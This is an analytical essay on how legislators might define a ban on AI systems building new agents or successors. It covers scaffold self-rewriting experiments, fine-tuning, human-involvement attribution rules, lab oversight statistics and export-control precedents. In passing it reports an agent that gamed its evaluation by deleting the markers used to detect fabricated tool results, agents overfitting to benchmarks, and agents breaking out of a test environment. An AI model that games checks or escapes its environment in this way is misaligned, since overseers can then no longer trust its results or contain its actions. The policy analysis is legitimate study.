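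Some researchers have made scaffold rewriting their main goal. The best-known early experiment is the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), from the University of British Columbia and Sakana AI. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) outlines its design. It began with one simple coding agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that could only run commands and edit files. In each of 80 iterations, the system picked a parent from its archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few children. The parent read the logs of its own attempts, proposed a new feature and changed its own code to produce a child. The system tested each child on 10 tasks, then tested promising ones on 50 and then 200. With the model's weights frozen throughout, the best agent's score on a set of real programming problems rose from 20% to 50%. The developers estimated that a run cost about $22,000. When they asked the system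 to stop its agents from making up tool results, one agent scored well by removing the markers used to detect the made-up results.

Another 2025 system, the Self-Improving Coding Agent of Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, used its best version so far to improve the code. Its score rose from 17% to 53% on a sample of similar problems. Both experiments started from very plain scaffolds, so a current model in a mature scaffold may have less room for improvement. Later systems search differently. The Huxley–Gödel Machine chooses parents by how well their descendants do, because an agent that scores well now does not always produce the best descendants. Live-SWE-agent edits its scaffold while working on a real task, so there is no separate improvement phase for an inspector to watch for.

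In the current form of this research, an agent is a pair $\mathcal{A}_t = (\theta, \Sigma_t)$, where $\theta$ is the weights and $\Sigma_t$ is the scaffold after $t$ rounds of rewriting. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) uses this notation and keeps $\theta$ fixed throughout. Each new agent persists and becomes the basis for the next. The scaffold is a store of source code, so a person can read every change before anyone runs the result. The changes provide an excellent record if the developer keeps it and lets somebody inspect it, but reading them does not reveal how capable the new agent is.

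Nobody knows how far this can go without new weights. Bobadilla-Suarez expects an eventual ceiling but argues that a frozen model may still behave in new ways before reaching it, because each rewritten tool can make new changes possible. The paper proposes an experiment to test this hypothesis but does not run it. The survey cautions that agents can also tune themselves to a particular benchmark, and recommends altering the test problems to check whether a gain is real. It also recommends training useful scaffold discoveries into the model when they carry over to other tasks, which would move improvements that began as text into the weights.

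### Changing the weights, or helping people to change them

An AI that fine-tunes an open model leaves behind a new file of weights, which may be many gigabytes. A common method is to record an agent completing tasks and train the open model to produce the same steps. In the 2024 SWE-Gym experiment, training a 32-billion-weight model this way on fewer than 500 recordings raised its score on real programming problems from 7.0% to 20.6%. Today's agents could carry out the same kind of training from a single instruction.

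If each recording were 20,000 tokens long and the training went through all of them five times, the run would take about $10^{19}$ FLOP, one ten-thousandth of the draft treaty's limit on further training. One AI chip could do this in seven hours, although in practice the run would need several chips to have enough memory. Renting them might cost less than a meal. Unless the developer published the weights, the remaining traces would be a file and a rental record.

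When an AI makes training data or practice tasks, people still run the training. The AI only writes text, perhaps a large collection of solved problems or a set of programming exercises with automatic tests. Writing a billion tokens would take $2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. Training on this text can make a model much more capable. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its reasoning model R1, and the smaller models gained much of R1's skill at mathematics.

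AI systems may also produce data of this kind without being asked to. Frieder's system records exactly what its agents do, and the recordings can be used to train later models. An agent that solves puzzles could therefore be producing training data for its successor, and its work would look the same whether or not anyone later trained on it. Once a developer has mixed such data with the rest of the training data, the finished weights contain no label showing which parts of the data came from an AI.

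A training method can leave an even fainter trace, since it may be one idea in a paper or a few changed lines of code, and it may affect every later model. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an agent built on its Gemini models, had found a faster way to do a calculation used in training Gemini, which cut the training time by 1%. On a run the size of GPT-4's, 1% is about $2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, or twice the draft treaty's limit for further training. AlphaEvolve did not build an agent. But if using an AI's idea were enough to make a model count as AI-made, every Gemini model trained with the faster code would count, and so would any rival's model trained with the same method. Later models would keep counting indefinitely, because developers don't unlearn a good method.

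Running the whole development of a model combines all of these acts. The AI chooses the design, collects the data, writes the code, starts the training, reads the results and decides what to try next. The computation may take a few hours on a rented chip, as in Conitzer's experiment, or more than $10^{25}$ FLOP at a frontier developer. A frontier run occupies many thousands of chips for months and leaves far more records than any of the other acts. It also offers the greatest possible gain in ability, since new weights can exceed any limit on what the old ones could do.

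| Act by an AI | What changes | Does the result outlast the task? | Rough computing | Ability it can add | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts subagents | Text | Usually not | $10^{17}$ FLOP for a job | Mostly speed and longer tasks | A log |
| Writes a new agent's prompt and tool list | Text | Yes, if saved | $10^{14}$ FLOP | Small, unless the tools are new | A short file |
| Rewrites its own scaffold | Software | Yes, if saved | $10^{17}$ FLOP for an edit; $22,000 for the 2025 search | Large in some tests | Changed code, perhaps with a history |
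| Fine-tunes an open model to act autonomously | Weights | Yes | $10^{19}$ FLOP for a small job | Moderate to large for that model | New weights; a bill for chips |
| Makes training data or tasks | Text, then weights when people train on it | Yes | $10^{20}$ FLOP for a billion tokens, plus the training | Large | Files, hard to identify once mixed |
| Invents a training method | An idea or code, then weights when people use it | Yes | Varies with the experiments needed | Small to very large, across many models | A paper or a few lines of code |
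| Runs a whole development programme | Weights and usually software | Yes | From chip-hours to above $10^{25}$ FLOP | The largest | Weights, experiment records, heavy chip use |

### When does a model become an agent?

A bare loop that turns a model into an agent can be about a dozen lines of code. A useful definition should distinguish the model without those lines from the model with them.

The standard textbook, Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. A thermostat meets this definition. A plain language model arguably does too, if reading and producing text count as perceiving and acting. In that case, adding the loop would not turn the model into an agent, because it would already be one.

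The European Union's AI Act regulates "AI systems" and requires only that they operate with "varying levels of autonomy", which can be very low. The Act distinguishes models from systems, and a model becomes part of a system once it has further components, such as a chat window. A chatbot with no tools is therefore already an AI system under the Act, and adding an agent loop doesn't change that.

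Anthropic's 2024 guide *Building Effective Agents* makes a distinction that would probably suit a drafter of this ban. It defines an agent as a system in which the model directs its own process and use of tools, and a workflow as one in which ordinary code fixes the order of the steps in advance. A model on its own is neither, but it becomes an agent when it runs in a loop that lets it choose the next action. However, a developer could write a program with fixed stages and let the model choose freely inside each one, and a court would then have to decide how much choice makes an agent.

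Some definitions require much more. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes an "AI scientist" as an autonomous or semi-autonomous agent that can form hypotheses, plan experiments and carry out research from start to finish with minimal human supervision. A dozen-line loop around a strong model might meet this definition, but the same loop around a weak model would not, because the model would soon get stuck. Whether a loop creates an AI scientist therefore has to be tested, and the word "semi-autonomous" makes the boundary even less clear. The paper also notes that these systems typically contain several agents and may include people. On that view, an agent that starts a subagent may only be adding a part to an existing system.

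Defining an agent as the pair $(\theta, \Sigma)$ avoids asking how autonomous the system is. A plain model supplies only $\theta$, and the loop adds $\Sigma$. But changing either part gives a different pair, so an agent that adds one line to its memory file has, strictly speaking, produced a new configuration. This definition is adequate for tracking an experiment but unworkable for defining a criminal offence.

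Suppose an AI trains a powerful model entirely by itself, and a person adds the loop. Under Anthropic's definition, the AI has made a model and the person has made the agent. If instead people spend a year training the model and an AI writes the dozen-line loop, the AI has made the agent. A ban on AI-made agents would therefore prohibit an AI from writing the loop but allow it to train the model, which is far more work.

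A drafter could respond by covering any model that someone could easily turn into an agent. American firearms law similarly covers weapons that "may readily be converted" to fire as well as those that already do. But the word "agent" would then do little to narrow the ban, because a dozen lines of code can put nearly any language model into a loop. The models differ mainly in how well they then perform. The drafter could cover only models that, once converted, complete a set of tasks unaided, but would have to choose the tasks, the passing score and the scaffold, and the ARC-AGI-3 results show how much performance depends on the scaffold.

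### When is it new, and when is it a successor?

Even with a perfect definition of "agent", a drafter would have to decide whether an AI has made a new agent or only done something with an existing one. The simplest test is whether the weights have changed. It excludes subagents and text files, and a company knows in advance whether a job will train anything. But changed weights are a poor sign of how much more an AI can do. The test would exclude the Darwin Gödel Machine and whatever accounts for the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores, yet it would count a fine-tune that taught a model to write in the style of Jane Austen.

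A persistence test would separate a subagent that disappears after its task from a helper that stays in a folder. A drafter might combine it with independent operation, meaning that the new system can start and keep working when its maker is not running. The combined test seems closer to what people fear, but it would also make some simple tools illegal. If someone asked an AI to have their email sorted every morning, and it wrote a prompt and a schedule for a small agent to do so, that agent would be banned because it persists and runs on its own. An AI agent could also comply with the ban by deleting its subagents after every job and saving only the instructions for making them again, since those instructions are a text file that is not itself running.

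Greater ability is the test closest to the worry about recursive self-improvement, but it is also the hardest to apply beforehand. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)*, a 2025 essay, argues that a ban has to apply to measurable precursors, because a rule defined by the catastrophe takes effect too late. It takes as its model nuclear agreements, which use figures such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. Greater ability comes before a catastrophe, but a developer still often learns of it only after building the system. The essay also warns that politicians will otherwise settle for limits on computing, which companies will learn to get around. Scaffold rewriting suggests that this warning is sound, but the essay's suggested replacements, such as a demonstrated ability to replicate or seize resources, would need tests of their own.

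Measuring ability before and after does not solve this either, because the result can depend on the test setup. On ARC-AGI-3's standard setup, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 81.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3%. If a model at Fable's level had built one at Astra's level, the new model would count as less capable than its maker under that setup, but might not under another. Large gains can also build up in small steps. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 30 percentage points over 80 iterations, an average of less than 0.4 points each, so a rule that exempted insignificant improvements could exempt every step. The actual gains were uneven, however, and many of the children were not ancestors of the winner. The Huxley–Gödel Machine raises another problem, because an agent with a mediocre score may be the one whose descendants do best. A rule that compared each child only with its parent could treat that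 agent as harmless.

In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines with an indicative threshold for when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider in their own right under the AI Act, with duties such as documenting the model. A modification meets the threshold if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate that amount, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP for models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, and a third of $10^{23}$ FLOP for other general-purpose models. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the Commission acknowledged that few modifications were then large enough to meet the threshold.

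A third is a very high threshold for this purpose. An open model with 32 billion weights, trained on 18 trillion tokens, took about $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train. To become the provider of a modified version, someone would have to use more than $10^{24}$ FLOP, which is over a hundred thousand times what the small fine-tuning job described above would take. That job could still turn a model that answers questions into one that works through tasks alone. The guidelines also treat a company's work on its own model, from the first large training run onward, as part of the same model's life. So an AI that retrained its maker's flagship model every night for a year would never produce a *new* model under these rules. The rules are reasonable for the Commission's purpose, which was to decide who should do the paperwork for a modified model, but a ban that borrowed the fraction would cover almost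 no fine-tuning.

"Successor" is also hard to define. It could mean the next model in a company's line, a model derived from its maker's weights, or whatever takes over its maker's job. A model often meets one of these definitions but not the others. A company may release a small model after a large one, and the later model is then weaker and replaces nothing. The next generation is usually trained from fresh weights, so it inherits none of its maker's. An AI at one company could also design a model for a competitor, and that model would be neither in the first company's line nor derived from the maker's weights. Defining a successor as any AI system that another AI system helped to make would cover all these cases, but it would also cover contributions as small as AlphaEvolve's 1% reduction in Gemini's training time.

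The table applies the tests to what the AI itself produces in each of the seven acts. The test for greater ability uses the AI that did the work as the baseline.

| Act by an AI | Changed weights | Persistence | Independent operation | Greater ability | More than a third of the original computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts subagents | No | No | No, if they stop with the agent that started them | Seldom | No |
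| Writes a new agent's prompt and tool list | No | Yes, if saved | Yes, if it can start without its maker | Seldom | No |
| Rewrites its own scaffold | No | Yes, if saved | Yes | Yes, if the edit works | No |
| Fine-tunes an open model to act autonomously | Yes | Yes | Yes, once it has a loop | Seldom, if a frontier model did the work | Almost never |
| Makes training data or tasks | No | Only the data | No | Only in the later model | No |
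| Invents a training method | No | Only the method | No | Only in later models | No |
| Runs a whole development programme | Yes | Yes | Yes, once it has a loop | Depends on the project | Does not apply to a model trained from scratch |

Definitions of "agent" differ on which of these acts produce one. Anthropic's definition includes subagents, saved helpers and the agent that results from a scaffold rewrite, but it excludes a fine-tuned or new model until somebody adds a loop. The textbook definition would probably include the bare models as well, and the AI Act's definition would include them once they had an interface. The "AI scientist" description would exclude most everyday subagents, because they do one narrow part of a job. Defining an agent as a mathematical pair would include every act that produces a model with a scaffold, even editing a note. None of these definitions includes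 training data or training methods.

A combined test works better than any single one. The ban could cover persistent systems that can run without their maker, but only if an AI had changed their weights or rewritten their control logic. This would allow ordinary subagents, as well as the mail sorter if it used an existing loop. It would prohibit the fine-tuned agent, the fully automated programme and the Darwin Gödel Machine once the new system was running. It would also prohibit an AI from fixing a bug in another agent's control logic, which happens constantly in ordinary software work, so the drafter would need to either exempt repairs or measure how much a repair improved the agent.

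The combined test would still leave out an AI that writes the training data or invents the training method, although either contribution could improve the next model more than a year of scaffold edits. To include these cases, the ban would have to cover AI contributions to training runs that people manage, and its scope would then depend on how much of the work those people did.

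## How much human involvement would take an act outside the ban?

A ban that covered training runs managed by people would need an attribution rule to decide whether work counts as a person's or an AI's. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller model, Luna, and had saved the company's researchers several weeks. (Post-training is the further training that turns a raw model into a useful product.) Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, note that OpenAI's 81-page system card, which covers safety testing, does not mention Sol's contribution. Under a ban on AI-made successors, Luna's status would depend on who did what and which parts of the work mattered.

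A drafter has roughly four rules to choose from. The work could count as human if people authorized it, reviewed each step, made the key decisions, or did more than a fixed share of it. Under any of these rules, a company might try to comply by having someone approve work that nobody has really examined.

### Authorization and review

Authorization is the easiest of these to define and to satisfy. Requiring it would forbid an agent from starting a training run that nobody had requested, which is useful because OpenAI's agents have already broken out of a test environment. But one manager's approval would make a fully automated development programme legal, as with the "explicit human authorization" in the 2025 red-line example.

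Requiring a person to review each step would prohibit that programme and most of what AI companies now do. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Checking each decision for ten seconds would take about 17,000 people working full time for the month. Anthropic instead has software screen every action before the agent carries it out, and in August it blocked about one action in 47,000. A second system examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, of which about 50 go to a person.

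A "step" could be something larger, such as a finished document or a complete change to the code, but there would still be too much to read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents produced. Staff have responded by building tools to keep track of the agents.

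Anthropic's engineers also have help from an automated Claude reviewer, which reads each proposed code change before it joins the codebase. Anthropic estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. A statute would have to settle whether an engineer has reviewed a change if they approved it because Claude found nothing wrong.

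People are often poor at this kind of checking even when they have the time. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are unable to provide the oversight the policies expect.

European privacy law has dealt with nominal human involvement before, because it restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. SCHUFA, a German credit-rating agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A ban on successors could borrow this approach and disregard any approval that merely followed an AI's recommendation. A court would then need evidence of how the person had decided, because a careful person sometimes follows a recommendation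 after judging it to be right.

The best answer to approval without review is to attach a name and a penalty to the approval. Under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and finance chief of an American public company must certify its financial reports, and wilfully certifying a false one can bring up to 20 years in prison. No chief executive checks every invoice. The threat gives them a reason to demand records and controls from the people below them, so that they can sign safely. A research director who had to certify each new model might likewise insist on smaller projects, readable explanations and regular tests of the reviewers. (Airports test their screeners by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens. An AI company could slip flawed proposals into its review queue.)

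This works only if the certificate states something that would be false if the director didn't understand the project. A director who had read nothing could truthfully sign "I approved this project", but an investigator could test "I can explain why we chose this training method and what we tried instead" by asking. Conitzer's working group worried about people approving proposals that they could no longer follow. An honest director in that position would refuse to sign and the project would stop, which supporters of a ban would presumably accept. A less honest director might sign anyway, and a prosecutor would have to prove that the director knew the statement was false.

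### Who makes the key decisions?

Under a rule based on key decisions, an AI could do nearly all of the work as long as people made those decisions. There is a precedent in US patent law, which treats someone who conceived an invention as an inventor, but not someone who only built it to instructions, however long that took. In January 2025, the US Copyright Office similarly concluded that writing prompts does not generally give a person enough control over an AI's output to be its author. By the same reasoning, an engineer who only asks an AI for a better model has not designed that model.

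The drafter would have to list the decisions that count as human involvement. IFP describes a common division of AI research into software engineering (the code for experiments and training runs) and research taste (judging what is worth trying). Recent experiments suggest that AI can now do most of the engineering unaided but is much weaker at research taste.

Kirgis and colleagues tested both abilities. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when tables of data no longer resemble the data a model was built for. The model ran in a scaffold called OpenClaw and had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented chips and access to the open web for each question. The original researchers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

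The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers. People intervened to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a clearer rewrite. Nine of the eleven study collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

But the researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with ambitious ideas that resembled the researchers' own, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and dropped them too soon. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Each agent could ask a subagent to review its draft, and across about fifteen rounds of revision the subagents never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their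 claims, although they had more than half of their model budget left. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, and that agent failed in much the same ways.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written what they were reading. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released stronger models since. A drafter faces a larger uncertainty because Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research. Anthropic argues that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. In one test, people chose the problem of supervising a stronger model with a weaker one and wrote the scoring rules, and Anthropic's agents outperformed two researchers. If most development is like that, people could make all the key decisions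 in an afternoon by choosing a goal and a test, and AI could do the remaining months of work.

A list of key decisions would also need a rule for borrowed ideas. An AI might recall a method that people published, adapt it and use it to train a model. People devised the method, but nobody decided to use it in this project. Counting the idea as a human contribution would exempt a great deal from the ban, since almost all of a model's knowledge about training comes from human work.

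Companies could also meet this rule by having staff approve an agent's choices without really reviewing them. An agent might offer an engineer three training methods, recommend the second and explain why. If the engineer picks the second, a person has formally made the decision, although the agent found the options and supplied all the reasons. Counting how often engineers reject such recommendations would not show whether they really review them, since an engineer who accepts every one may be careless or may have a very good agent.

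### Counting the human share

A fixed share looks more objective. One of the most detailed attempts to measure it is Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. The company estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI R&D in August, up from under 1% in February. (KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report, dates the starting figure of 1% to March.)

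To make the estimate, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude then assigned automation levels from 0 to 5. The scale comes from Epoch AI, a research group that had used it to rate its own list of more than sixty AI R&D tasks.

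At level 5, the AI works without human intervention. At the level below, "leads", the AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt and people only supervise. None of the work that Anthropic measured had reached level 5, but more than 90% was at "collaborates" or above. A ban limited to fully autonomous development would therefore have prohibited none of that work.

"Only supervise" could describe an engineer who checks every result or one who glances at a summary, so the 26% does not show how much oversight remained. The figure also depends on how one weights the tasks. Choosing the design of the next model and tidying up its log files might each count as one category, though they differ greatly in how much they affect what the model can do.

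Another weakness is that Anthropic uses its own models to do the rating. Using a separate Claude keeps one run of the model from rating its own work, but the two may make the same mistakes, for example about how much a person contributed in a conversation that left no record. It is hard to guess whether this would raise or lower the estimate. Under a legal cap, the company would have a clear reason to want a low figure and would also control the rater.

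A company could cross such a cap suddenly. In August, about two thirds of the work was collaborative but not AI-led, and a modest drop in human input could move much of it up to "leads". If the law had capped AI-led work at 20%, Anthropic would have gone from far below the limit to above it in about six months.

The share of code written by AI is much higher, already over 80% at Anthropic in May, but that figure and the 26% measure different things. If a researcher designs an experiment and Claude writes all the code for it, AI's share of the code is 100%, but the researcher may still have led the work.

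Code is a poor measure of progress too. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, guessed in 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. Anthropic's figures fit that guess. Its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Yet in its August risk report, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company did not believe that AI had made its research twice as fast. A company could also easily meet a quota for human-written code by paying people to retype what the AI had written.

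An outside assessment has not produced a firmer public figure. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, had close access to Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure what to make of it.

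Any fixed share of human work would also become harder to meet as AI improved. IFP cites a simple METR forecast in which AI has automated more than 99% of AI R&D tasks by 2032. If that is even roughly right, a company required to have people do a tenth of the work would eventually have to stop developing models or give people tasks that AI could do better.

### One project under several rules

Suppose a company wants a better coding agent. Two engineers work on it full time for eight weeks, a total of 640 hours. Their agents work for 3,840 hours, which matches the 6-to-1 ratio that Wilmers and colleagues found at Anthropic. The research director approves the project at the start. The engineers choose the goal, write the tests that the new model must pass and decide to release it. The agents choose the training data and method, write 95% of the code and run the training, while the engineers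 read daily summaries. The agents lead five of the project's 20 tasks.

| Rule for counting the project as human | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A person authorized it | The director approved it | Legal |
| A person reviewed each step | The engineers read summaries | Illegal |
| People chose the goal and decided on release | The engineers did both | Legal |
| People chose the data and the training method | The agents did both | Illegal |
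| People did at least half of the work, measured in hours | People worked 14% of the hours | Illegal |
| People did at least half of the work, measured in code | People wrote 5% of the code | Illegal |
| People led or shared at least half of the tasks | People led or shared 15 of the 20 | Legal |

The model is identical in every row, with the same weights, the same abilities and the same hidden faults, if it has any.

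The company could also change some of these results easily. It could satisfy the rule about data and training methods by telling the agents to stop once they had found two good options for each, then having an engineer pick, which might take ten minutes. It could satisfy the rule about hours by assigning ten more engineers for the eight weeks, even if they had nothing useful to do. Or it could run the same agents on hardware six times as fast. The agents would then finish in 640 hours, making the project legal even though people had done no more of the work.

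A requirement for a certificate from the research director would be harder to satisfy this way if the certificate had to cover the reasons for the training method. The agents chose the method, and the engineers know it only from summaries, so neither the director nor the engineers could yet explain the choice. Before the release, somebody would have to study the agents' experiments closely enough to defend the choice under questioning. If nobody could, the director would have to withhold the signature or risk prosecution.

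## What do export controls show about defining such a rule?

Governments have long used export control lists to identify dangerous technologies before anyone misuses them. The lists describe dual-use items, which are goods, software and know-how with both legitimate civilian uses and dangerous ones, and a company may need a licence to send a listed item abroad. Their drafters want to prevent bombs and spying campaigns, but they have to do so by describing valves, chips and programs that are mostly harmless. Drafters of a ban on AI-made agents would have the same difficulty, since most such agents do harmless work such as sorting email or fixing bugs.

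Export controls apply when an item crosses a border or reaches a foreign customer, and they usually do not restrict what a company makes at home. A successor ban would apply to building the system itself, a step that may have no equivalent of a customs declaration.

### How a control list works

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 countries that includes the United States, Russia and most of Europe. Its members agree on a common list of dual-use items and revise it once a year by consensus. Each country then writes the entries into its own law. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination and sometimes the customer.

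The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2015) has very specific entries. It covers shaped explosive charges only if they contain more than 90 grams of explosive and are at least 75 millimetres across. It covers some carbon-fibre materials but exempts semi-finished pieces for sporting goods and cars. Body armour needs no licence when owners take it with them for their own protection. Under a note on metals, exporters should not evade the control by passing off raw material as a finished product.

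An exporter can apply most of this by measuring a product's size and weight, and nobody has to predict what the buyer will do. *The problem with defining an AGI ban by outcome*, the lawyer's essay that favours measurable precursors, also draws on this tradition to argue for strict liability, under which a company breaks the law by crossing the line, whatever it intended. The essay compares a vague ban to tax law, which multinationals obey to the letter while still achieving most of what it was meant to prevent. It also notes that the EU AI Act's list of prohibited practices bans selling or using certain systems but not developing them.

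Strict liability is harsher for AI than for explosives exports because a developer cannot test a model before training it. American export law is also less strict than the essay implies, since the government can fine a company for an innocent mistake but can imprison someone only for a wilful violation. A successor ban could likewise allow fines, but not prison, when a training run unexpectedly produces a banned system.

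### The entry on intrusion software

The closest precedent for a successor ban is a 2013 Wassenaar entry on software for breaking into computers. Firms such as FinFisher and Hacking Team sold governments software that secretly took over a target's phone or laptop. According to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Cyber-surveillance export control reform in the United States*, France and Britain proposed the entry after campaigners warned that repressive governments were using such software against dissidents and reporters.

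The entry defines "intrusion software" by two conditions. The software must evade monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or defeat a device's protections. It must also take or change data, or alter a program's normal operation so that the program carries out instructions from outside.

However, the entry controls tools used with intrusion software, not the software itself. It covers systems, equipment and programs "specially designed" for the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" such software, along with the technology for developing it. A spyware company would therefore need a licence to export the console from which police manage infected phones, but the program on each phone is not a listed item. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Changes made to the lists 2012–2016* explains that each instance of intrusion software is different and that listing the software itself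 could make every infected device an export violation. For example, a journalist who flew home with a hacked phone could have broken the law.

The successor ban could copy this approach. A rule against subagents would run into both problems, but a rule about the systems that produce new agents would cover far fewer things, and they would last long enough to inspect.

Access Now, a digital rights group, says some of the confusion about the entry arose because the definition of intrusion software is separate from the list of controlled items. Many people read the definition and assumed it described what was restricted.

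Serious problems began in May 2015, when BIS published its draft of the American version in the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada. BIS said the draft covered penetration-testing products, which companies use to attack their own networks and find weaknesses before criminals do. It also covered "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". BIS would normally have refused licences for products that supported attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker. It admitted that it did not know what effect the rule would have.

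Security researchers objected that they do many of the same things as attackers. To prove that a flaw is serious, a researcher often writes a program that exploits it, then sends an explanation to the company that can fix it. If that company was abroad, the researcher might have needed a licence to send the explanation, or to discuss it with a foreign colleague in the same American office. Attackers would not have applied for licences, but Google said it might have to apply for thousands or even tens of thousands.

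BIS received almost 300 comments. According to the summary in the Federal Register (2021), many commenters said the entries covered more than intended and did not accurately describe their target. Others said the licences would burden legitimate work, and that the control on technology could cripple research. The United States returned to Wassenaar and negotiated changes to the text over 2016 and 2017. "Command and control" replaced the broader wording about operating intrusion software and communicating with it. New notes exempted ordinary software updates, as well as technology exchanged to report a vulnerability or respond to an attack.

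BIS published a new American rule in October 2021. Its most important addition was a licence exception that allows exports to most destinations, with restrictions on sanctioned countries, certain governments and some private customers. The exception doesn't apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that somebody will use the item on a computer system without permission from the system's owner. BIS expected the rule to produce 170 licence applications a year, at a total paperwork cost of $2,520. According to Mohawk Global's *Interim Rule for New Cybersecurity Export Controls Delayed to March* (2022), the rule took effect on 7 March 2022. That was more than eight years after Wassenaar adopted the entry.

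The definition of intrusion software survived all this. The negotiators mainly changed the text around it, narrowing the list of tools and exempting defenders, and BIS added a condition about permission. That condition distinguishes a penetration tester from a criminal hacker better than any description of their software, because both may use the same software.

A successor ban would need similar repairs, because the people who study the danger would be among the first to break the rule. A researcher who wants to find out whether AI systems pass their faults on to their successors has to let an AI make a successor and examine it. An exemption for such experiments would be reasonable, but a company could use it for ordinary development by calling the work safety research. Requiring the company's permission would not help much, since its agents usually have that already.

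A good definition also determines only whether someone needs a licence, and regulators still decide whether to grant it. Italy gave Hacking Team a licence to export to dozens of countries, and revoked it in 2016 after a leak exposed the firm's customers. Under Khanna's federal bill, the agency's decisions might similarly matter more than Congress's definition of self-improvement.

### Specially designed, or prepared

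The intrusion-software entry depends on the phrase "specially designed", which appears throughout the control lists. A laptop can run a spyware console without being specially designed for it. BIS considered replacing the phrase with lists of specific items. The Federal Register's *"Specially Designed" Definition* (2012) explains that this would have taken many years and needed the approval of the other countries that share the control lists.

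BIS instead adopted a definition, effective October 2013, that first catches items broadly and then releases some of them. An item is caught if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function that the list describes. The same phrase appears in the parallel definition for weapons, eCFR's *Specially designed*. A part, an accessory or a piece of software is also caught if it is for use in or with a listed item.

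The second rule would cover every screw in a controlled machine, so the definition releases many parts. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* gives nut-plates, a kind of fastener, as an example. A part is also released if an equivalent part is already in production for an uncontrolled product, or if its maker developed it for general use with no particular product in mind. To rely on general use, the maker needs documents from the time of development, such as design notes, marketing plans or contracts. Finished products have no separate releases. BIS's *"Specially Designed" FAQs* explains that the "peculiarly responsible" test determines both which finished products are covered and which are released. The procedure is complicated enough that BIS offers exporters an online *"Specially Designed" Decision Tool*.

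Applied to AI development, the test would probably cover a scaffold that starts training runs, compares the results and keeps the best model. It would probably leave out the general-purpose model inside that scaffold, because the model's programming skill is not peculiar to building AI. Leaving the model out would solve a problem with McNerney's proposed moratorium, which might stop a coding model from fixing login bugs. But it would leave the most capable part of the system uncontrolled, and an AI could rewrite the scaffold in minutes.

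The documentation requirement suits AI work better. An agent's instructions and logs usually show what somebody told it to make. A successor ban could require a company to produce them to show that it had built a general tool, and missing logs would count against the company.

The international rules on nuclear supplies use a slightly different phrase. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries may export equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making nuclear material only if international inspectors can monitor that material. The suppliers' lists adopt the phrase, and American law has used a close variant. The *Numerical Index to the Commerce Control List* lists nuclear reactors together with equipment "specially designed or prepared" for use with them.

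"Prepared" matters because it can cover an ordinary item that somebody has adapted, such as a pump designed for a dairy and later coated to handle uranium gas. AI agents are easy to prepare in this sense. A company can prepare a general coding agent to build a better model by giving it access to a training cluster, a set of tests and an instruction to do so, even though nobody designed the agent for this purpose.
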